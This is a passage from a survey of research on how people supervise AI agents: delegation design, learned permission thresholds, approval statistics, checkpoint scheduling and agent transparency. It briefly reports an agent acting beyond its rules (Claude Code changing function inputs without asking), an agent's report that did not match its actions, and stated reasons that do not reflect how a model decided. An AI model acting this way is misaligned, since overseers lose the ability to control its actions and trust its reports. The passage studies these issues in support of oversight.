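Maes replied that people give up some control whenever they take a car to a mechanic. They don't mind not knowing exactly how the mechanic will fix it, as long as the result is satisfactory and saves them time. But she agreed that users must understand the agent and must never feel out of control. In 1993, she and Kozierok had already accepted that giving an agent a lot of autonomy from the start would make people feel they had lost control. They thought gradual learning would solve this by giving the user time to work out how the agent decides. Their agent could also explain a suggestion by pointing to earlier cases in which the user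 had done the same thing.

Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting adaptation below the surface, as in a car engine that adjusts to the temperature while the driver's pedal works as usual. But a change from suggesting to acting affects the part of the system the user works with. If the clean-up agent used to wait for the manager's click before a merge and now doesn't, she needs to know. When its confidence first passes the threshold for a kind of merge, the agent could ask her whether it may do that kind alone from now on. She would then know which merges it does alone, and would only have to answer one question per kind.

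### Why the most accurate agent may be the wrong one

A permission such as "merge retail accounts without asking" works only if the manager can tell which accounts are retail. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines how this limit affects the design of the agent. In its model, a person either decides a case herself or hands it to the agent without reviewing the result. She can see some features of the case and the agent can see others. Cases that look the same to her form a category, and she has to treat them alike. She delegates a category if the agent does better in it, on average, than she would.

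One example in the paper is a shopping agent that has to set the highest price worth paying for an item. The person knows what she needs and how urgently, and the agent knows the market. The right prices in the following table are abstract numbers from a separate worked case in the paper. There are four kinds of purchase and four markets, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. The person knows only the kind of purchase, and the agent knows only the market.

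| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Purchase C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Purchase D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The loss from a wrong price is the square of the error, so an error of 3 gives a loss of 9. The person is always right about purchase C, because its price is 40 in every market. For each of the other purchases, her best choice is the row's average of 12, and her average loss over all four rows is 204.

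The agent that is most accurate by itself uses the average of each column: 14, 12, 40 and 10. She delegates purchases A, B and D to it and keeps C. But the agent's averages still include C, which raises its prices in three of the four markets. A designer who expects her to keep C can leave that row out, which changes the agent's prices to 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0.

| Agent | Average loss alone | Average loss together with the person |
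|---|---|---|
| Most accurate alone | 202 | 54.5 |
| Best delegate | 268 | 5.33 |

The best delegate performs worse alone than the other agent, but its team performs about ten times better. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the two teams can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

With the same numbers, widening the delegation can go wrong. If the person likes the best delegate's prices for categories A, B and D and so hands over C as well, the average loss rises from 5.33 to 268. The agent's good record covered only A, B and D, and the design that produced it made the agent worse at C.

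Finding the best delegate means choosing which categories it should handle. Four categories give 16 possible choices, and 30 give more than a billion. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. They give fast methods for some special cases. In one, the right action is the sum of a part that depends on what the person sees and a part that depends on what the agent sees, and the two kinds of information are independent. In another, one side has only a few features that the other lacks.

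A company could instead release a general agent, observe where people use it, redesign it for those uses and repeat. Each round improves the team's results until the process stops, but it can stop at a design that isn't the best one. In one of the paper's examples, the final agent handles two categories, while the best delegate handles a different category and takes nearly the opposite actions. In simulations of simple tasks, the process usually ended close to the best result when there were many features.

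A company might also design an agent so that people use it for as much as possible. Such an agent can do far worse than the best delegate, so the share of work people hand over is a poor measure of how well they delegate.

The model assumes that people know whether they or the agent would do better in each category. Greenwood and colleagues suggest that people could learn this from experience or from other users. The model also leaves out any wish to keep a decision for its own sake. The result therefore supports designing around the decisions people will keep, but it doesn't show how people find out which decisions they can safely give up.

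### Hedwig, an agent that learns when to check in

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent designed to learn from a developer's decisions where to ask, and to adjust how often it checks in.

The developer can write rules in ordinary language. Hedwig classifies each rule as a hard constraint or as guidance, and asks her to confirm its interpretation. "Never write to files under config/prod/" becomes a hard constraint, which the surrounding program enforces so that the language model can't override it. A preference for reusing existing code becomes guidance, which Hedwig adds to the model's instructions when relevant.

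When the language model proposes an action, Hedwig first checks it against the hard constraints. A simple statistical model, a logistic regression, then scores the action from 0 to 1 using 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the code it could affect, earlier approvals and denials, failed tests and the language model's confidence. The regression's weights start from the designers' assumptions and are updated after each of the developer's decisions. In the paper's demonstration, the score leads to one of three outcomes.

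| Score | What Hedwig does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Lets the action go ahead and lists it only in the summary at the end |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | Lets the action go ahead and flags it for inspection afterwards |
| Below 0.20 | Stops and asks the developer |

Hedwig becomes less likely to ask about a minor file in later sessions after the developer approves five changes to it, and more likely to ask about a more sensitive file after three denials. If the developer's overall approval rate is 90% or more, Hedwig also skips its review of low-risk plans.

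She can withdraw a single permission without erasing the rest of the record. If she revokes trust in changes to the API, the part of the code that other programs call, Hedwig will ask about every such change, even if she has approved many before. The manager could likewise stop the agent from merging freight accounts automatically but let it keep correcting phone numbers.

The middle band is riskier than it looks. The regression learns from the developer's approvals and denials, so its score estimates how likely she is to approve an action. If the estimate is accurate, she would refuse three out of four actions that score 0.25, yet all of them go ahead. She can usually undo a change to code, but the same bands would be dangerous for an agent that sends emails or deletes customer records. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that Hedwig doesn't yet consider whether an action is reversible. Users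 of Maes and Kozierok's agents could account for reversibility manually.

Shukla and colleagues trained the regression on decisions by three invented developers. The published weight on risky types of change rose by 0.24 for the cautious developer and fell by 0.33 for the permissive one. According to the paper, a positive shift makes Hedwig more likely to approve changes automatically, so it would become more lenient about risky changes for the cautious developer. Either the sign is wrong or the regression learned the wrong preference, and a developer who inspected these weights couldn't tell which. The weight on the language model's confidence rose for all three developers, which is a concern if agents tend to be overconfident.

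### Eleven operations and no real users

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. Hedwig learned from 20 artificial decisions by a cautious or a permissive developer, replayed three times. Claude Code received written rules stating the same preferences. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, read the rules and judged which operations needed a check-in.

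| Developer | Check-ins needed | Hedwig | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | All 4, plus 2 needless ones | 2, and no needless ones |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 needless ones | None |

For the cautious developer, Hedwig made all of the needed check-ins (a recall of 1.00), while Claude Code made half of them (0.50). Claude Code made two changes to how functions receive their inputs, although its rules told it to ask first. For the permissive developer, Claude Code did exactly what the judge expected, while Hedwig interrupted four times unnecessarily. Shukla and colleagues say these interruptions are partly deliberate, because Hedwig keeps some checks on changes to a program's structure even for developers who approve nearly everything.

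The difference in recall comes from two operations in a single run, so another run could easily have differed. The comparison also left out Claude Code's standard permission prompts, which appear whatever the developer's preferences are. Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative. It shows that a record of decisions can affect when Hedwig asks for approval. No real developer used Hedwig over weeks or months, so the evaluation can't show whether people's approvals would teach it to ask at the right moments.

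### What a record of approvals proves

The manager has watched the agent make 60 merges, all of them correct. If the merges are independent and the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of 60 successes is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%.

The rule of three is a general shortcut that puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n after n successes and no failures. A limit of 1% requires about 300 successes, and 0.1% requires about 3,000. Five successes, which could give Maes and Kozierok's agent full confidence, are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%.

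The rule needs independent cases that someone has judged correctly. Sixty merges from one badly imported file may all repeat the same easy pattern. Shukla and colleagues replayed Hedwig's 20 artificial decisions to produce 60 training steps, but these still count as only 20 cases, and 20 successes put the limit at about 14%.

Approvals can also be wrong. In an experiment on approving agents' commands, people approved 86.4% of the dangerous ones. Suppose the manager thinks a certain kind of merge is equally likely to be always dangerous or never dangerous, and a reviewer approves one. If the reviewer approves all safe merges and 10% of dangerous ones, the chance that this kind is dangerous falls from 50% to 9%, but if the reviewer approves all safe merges and 86.4% of dangerous ones, it falls only to 46%.

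To match one approval by the careful reviewer, the careless one has to approve n merges of this kind, where

0.864ⁿ = 0.10, so n = ln 0.10 / ln 0.864 ≈ 15.8.

About 16 careless approvals therefore provide as much evidence as one careful approval. This assumes that both reviewers approve every safe merge and that each approval is a fresh judgement. If both instead reject 5% of safe merges, the number rises to about 24. If the careless reviewer clicks out of habit, the 15 approvals after the first may add no evidence.

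Most agents are wrong only some of the time, and for them the rule of three gives a better estimate. If a reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, 60 approvals in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 36%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 440 approvals in a row, compared with about 66 from a reviewer who catches 90%. The gap between the two reviewers is smaller than 16 to 1 because this calculation estimates how often failures happen, rather than testing whether a whole kind of action is dangerous.

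Hedwig's rule, which uses a 90% approval rate to decide when to reduce checks, looks weak. A reviewer who approves all safe actions and 86.4% of dangerous ones would still approve 93% overall if half of the agent's actions were dangerous. Their approval rate would fall below 90% only if about three quarters of the actions were dangerous. For a reviewer who approves all safe actions but only 10% of dangerous ones, it would fall below 90% once about 11% were dangerous. The rule therefore reduces checks soonest for reviewers whose approvals are the weakest evidence that an action is safe. Users of coding agents auto-approve more as they gain experience, but that doesn't show how carefully they checked actions before.

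Hedwig also gets fewer approvals to learn from as delegation grows, because it no longer asks the developer about the actions it lets through. Failed tests can still lower the score, but only for errors that the tests cover. The manager could keep adding to the record by checking a few randomly chosen automatic merges against the original contracts each week. Sixty careful audits would support a stronger claim than hundreds of quick approvals.

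### Familiarity and reliability

After three months, the manager knows how the agent words its summaries, which records it checks first and when it is likely to ask. This familiarity helps her predict its behaviour and give it clearer instructions, but it isn't evidence that the agent's merges are reliable. If nobody audits the merges, she will become just as familiar with an agent that gets one in ten wrong.

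Designers who write about trust often mean something closer to familiarity. Brandeis University's *Agents*, lecture notes on a 1994 article by Maes, lists two problems in building an agent: competence, or how the agent acquires the knowledge to help, and trust, or how to make sure the user feels comfortable delegating. Maes told an interviewer in 1995 that trust "has to be earned, and that always takes time", according to Elon University's collection of old predictions. But a user's comfort with an agent is not necessarily enough reason to let it delete customer records.

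A prototype in the University of Washington's *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* adjusts more directly to the user's comfort. A monitoring agent estimates the task's complexity and risk and how comfortable the user seems. It adds explanations and approval gates for beginners or sensitive data, and removes them when the user's confidence recovers or the task ends. This may help a nervous beginner follow the work. But beginners are also likely to miss errors, so their growing comfort is a poor reason to remove a gate that protects sensitive data.

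Trust also spreads from one task to another. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) models a person's trust as a function that gives how strongly she expects the robot to succeed at each task. When she sees the robot succeed or fail, the model updates the whole function using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, so her trust also changes for similar tasks. This could be how someone who has seen the agent handle phone numbers flawlessly for a month comes to leave its merges unchecked. But the agent can still fail at a task that looks similar to ones it does well. In the shopping example, purchase C might look like any other purchase, but delegating it was disastrous.

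A new task should therefore start with its own record. So should a new model, because the rule of three assumes a constant failure rate. If the manager has checked 300 merges by the old model without finding an error, that model's failure rate is probably below 1%. If the company then switches to a new model that gets 10% of merges wrong, the 300 earlier successes won't reflect the higher failure rate.

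Her hard constraints still apply to the new model, as does what she has told the agent about which decisions she wants to make herself. She can also keep the 300 checked cases and test the new model on a copy of them before using it on the live database. If she can't run that test, she could count each old success as a fraction of a new one. At one fifth, 300 successes count as 60 and the limit goes back up to 5%, but the fraction is a guess about how similar the two models are.

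Hedwig saves its learned weights separately for each code repository, which helps when a developer moves to a different project. If the company replaced the language model, the new model would apparently inherit the permissions the old one had earned in that repository, unless the developer revoked them.

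## Experiments on when to inform and consult the human

The manager still has to check some of the agent's work even after 300 correct merges, either during the job or at the end. A check halfway through can catch an early error before it spreads, but it takes time even when nothing is wrong.

### How people check an agent's work

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise three existing agents. Each person completed five tasks, such as filling an online shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and directing an agent in the cooking game Overcooked.

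Most participants followed the same pattern, which the paper calls confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. They compared the final result with what they wanted. If it was wrong, they checked each step from the beginning until they found the first mistake. Then they told the agent how to fix it and waited while it repeated everything from that step onwards. The eight participants looked for an error in 35 of the 40 trials, and in 33 they had the agent correct one.

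The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, its activity list recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A person who read only the list would have missed the error.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, which is how most agents work. Being able to take over at any time didn't solve the problem. Six of them said they still didn't know when to look, so they had to watch constantly or risk missing the error.

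### A model that places checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that picks the checkpoints that minimize expected time. Horvitz's thresholds apply to a single decision, but in this setting an error at one step spoils all later steps.

Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint is at step j. If every step has the same chance p of being right, the expected time from step i to the end of the task is

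T(i, j) = C + pʲ⁻ⁱ V(j) + Σ pᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹(1 − p) [(m − i)D + F + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)]

C is the time for one check, D the time to inspect one step while looking for an error, F the time to explain the correction and R the time to redo one step. V(k) is the lowest expected time from step k to the end. The second term covers the case with no error. The sum covers each possible position m of the first error, from i + 1 to j. The program works backwards from the last step, so at each step it has already computed the best plan for the steps that follow. In the full model, each step can have its own error rate and times.

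For example, the clean-up agent works in four stages: standardising the addresses, finding duplicates, merging them and updating the billing system. A check takes the manager 2 minutes, and inspecting a stage takes 1 minute. The last stage has a 10% chance of error and takes 5 minutes to redo, so the expected time for that stage alone is (2 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.9, or about 2.9 minutes. Dividing by 0.9 accounts for the chance that the repeated stage also goes wrong.

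The table gives the expected minutes for all four stages, depending on when she makes her first check. After that check, she follows the best plan for the remaining stages, even if an error sends the agent back to the first stage. The figures leave out the agent's first run and the time to explain corrections, neither of which affects the choice.

| Chance of error per stage | Time to redo a stage | First check after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
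|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 min | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 | **3.4** |
| 10% | 5 min | 9.4 | **8.8** | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 30% | 5 min | **21.7** | 22.0 | 23.9 | 26.8 |
| 10% | 1 min | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 | **5.0** |
| 10% | 20 min | **18.2** | 18.5 | 20.9 | 25.0 |

If the chance of error is 10% and redoing a stage takes 5 minutes, she should check after stage 2 and again at the end. If the chance of error falls to 2%, or redoing a stage takes only 1 minute, one check at the end is best. If the chance rises to 30%, or redoing a stage takes 20 minutes, she should check after every stage.

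In the second row, the worst choice takes only 0.6 minutes longer than the best, so the exact position of a checkpoint often matters little. Simulations by Zhou and colleagues support this, since the model's schedule did only slightly better than random placement with the best average number of checkpoints. However, when some steps were much more likely to fail than others, the model put more checkpoints among those steps.

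The model optimistically assumes that the person notices every error at a checkpoint. In the first study, the eight participants failed to identify an existing error in five of their 40 trials. The model also considers only time. If the last stage sends invoices to customers, the agent can't take them back, so the manager should check before that stage even if errors are rare. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for such actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

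### Checkpoints compared with one check at the end

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's checkpoints on 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task, once with intermediate checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The error was at the same position in both versions of a task. When participants found the first wrong step, they marked it and the agent redid the work from there.

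| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Average time saved by checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 47.6 seconds (17.4%) |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 17.4 seconds (7.5%) |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 49.0 seconds (15.6%) |

On average, checkpoints reduced the time per task by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Participants made more checks, but each check took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps. Most of the time saved came from redoing less work. Waiting for the agent to carry out steps took up 78% of the total time, so a checkpoint that prevents a few repeated steps can easily save more time than it takes.

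The time saved depended heavily on where the error occurred. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because the earlier checks had found nothing and there was little work left to protect.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints, seven preferred one check at the end and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that checkpoints disrupted their work. They compared only these two arrangements, so the result doesn't show that they would prefer the model's schedule to, say, a check every four steps. Some also wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered easy, such as shopping, even though agents often failed at them. People who choose their own checkpoints may therefore set too few on tasks where agents often fail.

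Checkpoints clearly shorten the time people take to intervene on early errors. But the main results are times and preferences, so they don't show whether checkpoints also help people catch a larger share of errors.

### Messages before and after a car acts

An agent can also keep someone informed without waiting for them to respond. In driving, the timing of a message matters because the car may act within seconds. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested 32 people in a simulated car that drove itself. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each. In one drive the car gave no explanations. In another it explained each action seven seconds beforehand ("Rerouting, traffic reported ahead"), and in a third it explained each action within a second afterwards. In the remaining drive it gave its reason, then asked for permission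 seven seconds later.

Participants rated their trust significantly higher when the explanation came first than when they received no explanation (p = .013), a late explanation (p = .018) or a request for permission (p = .04). Based on the published test statistic, the four conditions account for about 13% of the variation in trust, after removing differences between individual drivers. Averaged over both timings, explanations did not raise trust significantly compared with no explanation. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly either.

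Drivers had more say when the car asked for permission, but they liked this less than an advance explanation and rated the car as less intelligent. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they placed the one with permission requests about level with the one with advance explanations. Du and colleagues suggest that drivers may have thought the car asked because it couldn't decide for itself.

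These results provide little evidence about calibrated trust, because the car always acted reasonably and drivers had no mistakes to catch. The events also differed between conditions, and a car that asks what to do about unclear lane markings may seem less capable than one that slows down for an oversized vehicle, regardless of when it sends its messages.

The manager would also benefit from hearing about a merge before it happens, while she can still object. But if the agent gave seven seconds' notice for each one, 1,000 merges would take almost two hours. The agent could instead announce a whole batch with one reason, such as a shared tax number.

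The content of a message also matters when there is little time to take it in. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested this with 64 students, who drove a simulator that braked automatically to avoid collisions. About a second before braking, the car told them what it was doing ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both or nothing, depending on the group. The timing was the same in all groups.

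Students who heard only what the car was doing drove off the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both what it was doing and why. Koo and colleagues think the shorter message made drivers feel that the car was responsible, so they became passive. Hearing only the reason made no difference compared with hearing nothing, although drivers who heard it accepted the system more.

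The road-edge result was the only significant one among six driving measures. If the six were independent and the messages had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be about 26%. Koo and colleagues also report that hearing both messages made drivers feel worse, but their numbers are inconsistent with that description. They define higher scores as more positive, yet the group they describe as least positive has the higher average.

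### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

If the manager sees "probably the same customer" before she compares two records, she may look for reasons to agree. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information. A designer can guard against it by showing the agent's recommendation only after she has decided.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested when to show an AI tool's assessments to 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw the AI's assessments together with the image. The other group had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it.

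The radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their provisional diagnosis, and they found the AI less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first did not make them slower. The other group gained little accuracy from following the AI more, even though the AI outperformed the radiologists, because they also accepted its mistakes. The order made hardly any difference for findings critical to the animal's life.

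Suppose the agent recommends what to do with 100 pairs of records and gets 10 wrong. If deciding first helps the manager catch three more of the wrong recommendations but also leads her to reject three more of the correct ones, her overall accuracy stays the same. Deciding first is still worthwhile if a wrong merge does more harm than leaving a duplicate in place.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, studied how wrong AI advice affects people's judgements. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged whether the defendant was guilty. A fictitious AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. One group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment before giving their own judgement, and the other group gave their own judgement first. Across the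 two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when it came before people's own judgement.

Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a Catalan system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then confirm or modify it, much as the manager responds to a permission prompt. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk reoffend. This fits with anchoring, but officials might agree for other reasons, such as not wanting to take the blame for a release.

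Earlier experiments differ on how much it matters whether people make their own judgment before or after seeing an AI's advice. According to Agudo and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that people who chose a food ingredient before seeing wrong AI advice did better than those who saw the advice first. Green and Chen found the highest accuracy when people predicted a defendant's behaviour before seeing an algorithm's prediction, though Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. Fogliato and colleagues also cite their own earlier experiment, which found no anchoring.

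The results may be mixed partly because people hold on to a first answer more firmly when they feel surer of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which 27 participants had first given a different answer from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, so someone who would otherwise switch half the time would switch about 37% of the time. The analysis adjusted for whether the participant and the AI were right, so confidence seems to make people resist good advice as well as bad. The researchers planned this analysis only after collecting the data.

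The benefit of deciding first may also depend on how the AI responds. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), some participants made a decision and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They accepted wrong advice about as often as people who received ordinary explanations. The paper suggests that an argument against someone's choice may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit.

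The manager could decide first on the merges that would do the most harm if wrong. This is only worthwhile if the agent shows her both full records, because a judgement based on its summary would hardly be independent.

### What short tasks with planted errors leave out

Planting errors lets researchers know exactly what a participant should catch, but it also makes errors unusually common. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. At the accuracy rates the study assumed, about a third of runs would contain no error, and in those runs intermediate checkpoints only add time. The 13.5% saving comes from comparisons in which both runs contained an error, so the average saving in ordinary use would probably be smaller, and it would shrink further with more reliable agents. In the model's simulation of a 16-step task, a single check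 at the end was best once each step was 99% reliable.

People who find an error in nearly every task have good reason to keep looking, but a manager who finds one error in 500 merges may stop. A session of about 15 minutes is too short to show when that happens, whether approval fatigue develops over months, or whether she gradually loses the skill to judge a merge herself.

Planted errors also need to be clearly wrong. In the first study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport connections, and participants couldn't easily say whether that was a mistake. The two freight accounts raise the same problem, because whether to merge them depends on what the manager wants.

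### People and agents working at the same time

Designers often discover what they want only when they see a draft. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when designers can change an agent's draft while the agent is still working. The agent worked on a shared canvas in the design program Figma, where people could see each change as it happened.

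Ten professional designers tried the first version of Son and colleagues' agent. It couldn't tell their edits from its own, so it sometimes undid or misinterpreted their changes, and designers who experienced this avoided stepping in again. Son and colleagues then built Cleo, which tracks who changed what and revises its plan when a person's edits conflict with it or suggest a new direction.

Twelve other designers used Cleo to design web pages, and discussed recordings of their work in interviews on the second day. The study covers 255 turns, each one run of the agent in response to a request. Designers watched the agent in 70% of turns and did something else while it worked in 69%, often doing both in the same turn. They worked on the canvas alongside it in 34%, gave it new instructions in 27% and stopped it in 7%.

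People stepped in because the quality of the work dropped (15% of turns) or because the agent had misunderstood the task (11%). They also stepped in because they wanted to see or use a result early (15%), thought of a new task for the agent (15%), were ready to refine details (10%) or had a new idea while watching (4%). A system that asks for help only when it predicts an error would miss many of these moments.

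Designers who weren't satisfied with the agent's work didn't always step in. Some who didn't yet know what the agent could do watched until it finished to see how well it would do, even when they saw a reason to intervene. Others had their own work to do and found correcting the agent too much trouble.

The designers expected the agent to understand why they had made an edit. Son and colleagues propose different responses to different kinds of edit.

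| What the designer does | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Changes one element directly | Work out whether to apply the change to similar elements |
| Completes a subtask that the agent hasn't reached | Remove it from the remaining plan |
| Copies unfinished work to develop it separately | Leave the copy alone and continue with the original |
| Reuses part of the agent's output | Preserve that part while continuing |

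The same question arises if the manager separates two freight accounts by hand while the clean-up agent is running. She may want to correct only that pair, or she may want the agent to leave all freight companies alone. If the agent can't tell which from the records, it is safer for it to ask her than to apply her edit everywhere.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that Cleo improves the work or gives people more control than an agent that takes turns with them. The percentages also depend on the type of task. People can easily see a misplaced button on a canvas, but a wrong merge among 40,000 records may never appear on the screen.

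Timing is also a problem when the person is doing the main work and the agent offers help. Son and colleagues cite a study of ProAIDE, a proactive programming assistant, in which users opened its suggestions more often after a commit (saving a set of changes) than after rejecting an AI edit. A commit is a natural break, whereas someone who has just rejected an edit may not want another suggestion. They also cite work which found that people may want proactive help but dislike suggestions to change what they are currently doing. Opening a suggestion shows that it came at a convenient moment, but the suggestion may still be wrong.

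### When there is no time during the task

Some work offers no convenient moment to inform or consult the human. In *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, Scali and Macredie (2019) argue that time pressure leaves an agent less time to explain itself and a person less time to understand it. The agent can shorten its messages or leave out information, but the person may then not understand them.

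One proposal is that the team practise a shorter way of communicating before a mission. In the example given, a person drives a vehicle while an agent navigates to a series of locations that it learns about along the way. When there are only a few, the agent gives the exact position of each and the order in which it plans to visit them. When there are too many, it describes which areas contain the most locations and gives an exact position only for the next one. The driver has to know both kinds of description equally well before the mission, and the agent should make it clear when it switches between them.

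The agent can leave detailed reasons until after the mission. Scali and Macredie note that techniques for explaining an AI system's complex predictions are generally practical only when there is no time pressure. An explanation given afterwards can help the driver prepare for the next mission, but it can't change the one that has just ended. The driver therefore has to make any personal decisions in advance, as rules for the agent to follow.

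Suppose the clean-up agent has to finish before invoices go out at midnight. That afternoon, the manager could tell it to hold any invoice that depends on a doubtful merge, and she could practise reading its short status messages on a few old cases. During the run, the agent would report only how many invoices it was holding. The next morning, it would show her the records and its reasons. She could still decide what to do with the held invoices, but not with a wrong invoice that the agent had sent without identifying a doubtful merge.

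Scali and Macredie had not yet tested their proposal when they published it. They planned to make a simulated task more complex and compare teams that changed how they communicated with teams that did not. The comparison would need to measure whether the shorter messages left out anything the person needed to stop a mistake, since a driver could understand every message and still not know about a hazard the agent left out.

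## Experiments on explanations and visible reasoning

How much an explanation can leave out depends on what the person needs it for. Suppose the clean-up agent proposes merging the two freight accounts and gives the reason "same tax number". The manager can use this reason to predict that the agent will merge any two accounts that share a tax number. She can also check this merge by comparing the reason with what she knows about the firm, or use the reason to decide whether to delegate freight companies to the agent again next month.

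An explanation can serve one of these aims but not another. "Same tax number" makes the agent easy to predict, but it doesn't help her see that this merge is wrong, because the two branches do share a tax number. Most experiments measure only one aim. A stated reason may also not be the real cause of an action, since language models can produce plausible explanations that don't match how they reached their output.

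### Three levels of transparency

In 2014, Chen and colleagues published the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which sorts what an agent can show into levels. It builds on Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive their surroundings, understand them and predict what will happen next. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of experiments based on the model, each level of transparency supports one of these steps. The clean-up agent could show information at all three levels before it merges the freight accounts.

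| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals, current actions and plans | "Removing duplicate customers. Next step: merge accounts 2041 and 3377." |
| 2 | Reasons, and the constraints it considered | "Both accounts have the same tax number. One customer may have several addresses." |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and uncertainty | "The customer will get one invoice a month instead of two. Chance that this is one customer: 90%. No information on who pays." |

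The manager might well approve the merge after reading the first two levels, because everything in them is true. She learns from the third level that one of the two invoices will disappear, which could remind her that the branches pay separately. The 90% estimate helps her only if it is realistic, and agents are often overconfident.

In the model, the levels are independent, so a designer could show projected outcomes without reasons. The experiments usually add one level on top of another. They can therefore show whether adding projected outcomes to reasons helps, but not whether projected outcomes alone would be enough.

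### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a preferred plan and a backup. In three of eight cases, the preferred plan was wrong and the backup was the correct choice. Each participant used all three versions of the display. Stowers and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface and tested uncertainty separately from the other level 3 information.

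| | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Displays compared | Level 1; levels 1 and 2; all three levels | Levels 1 and 2; the same with projected outcomes; the same with outcomes and uncertainty |
| Best decisions | With all three levels | With outcomes and uncertainty |
| Response time | No increase | Longer with more information |
| Reported workload | No increase | No increase |
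| Reported trust | Rose with each level | Rose with more information |

Both experiments measured how well people check one result. In the first, participants with the full display were best at accepting the preferred plan when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. This is stronger evidence than a rise in acceptance or trust, which an explanation could produce just by being persuasive.

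The full display may have helped because it contained information that people needed to compare the two plans. Learning that the preferred plan would probably lead to a late arrival, for example, tells a person something about the mission as well as the agent. The participants also had good reason to read carefully, because the agent was wrong in three of eight cases.

Showing uncertainty may slow people down and add to their workload. Reported workload didn't increase in either experiment, but Helldin and colleagues (2014) found that people who classified targets with an automated system worked more slowly and reported more workload when they saw how uncertain the system was. They also classified more targets correctly.

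Another experiment in the 2018 review tested how well people predict an agent. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a small robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They answered questions about what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen to it next. They predicted its future state better when the display included projected outcomes than when it showed only the first two levels. They also understood its reasons better, although the display accounted for only about 6% of the variation. Adding information about uncertainty to the display brought no further benefit.

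The better predictions are less impressive than they sound because the display showed the robot's own forecast of its resources and arrival time, so participants could answer some of the questions by reading it. The result doesn't show that they could have predicted the robot's behavior in a situation the display didn't cover. The manager needs to be able to make that kind of prediction about the clean-up agent if she wants to leave it alone for an hour.

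### Reasons for changing a convoy's route

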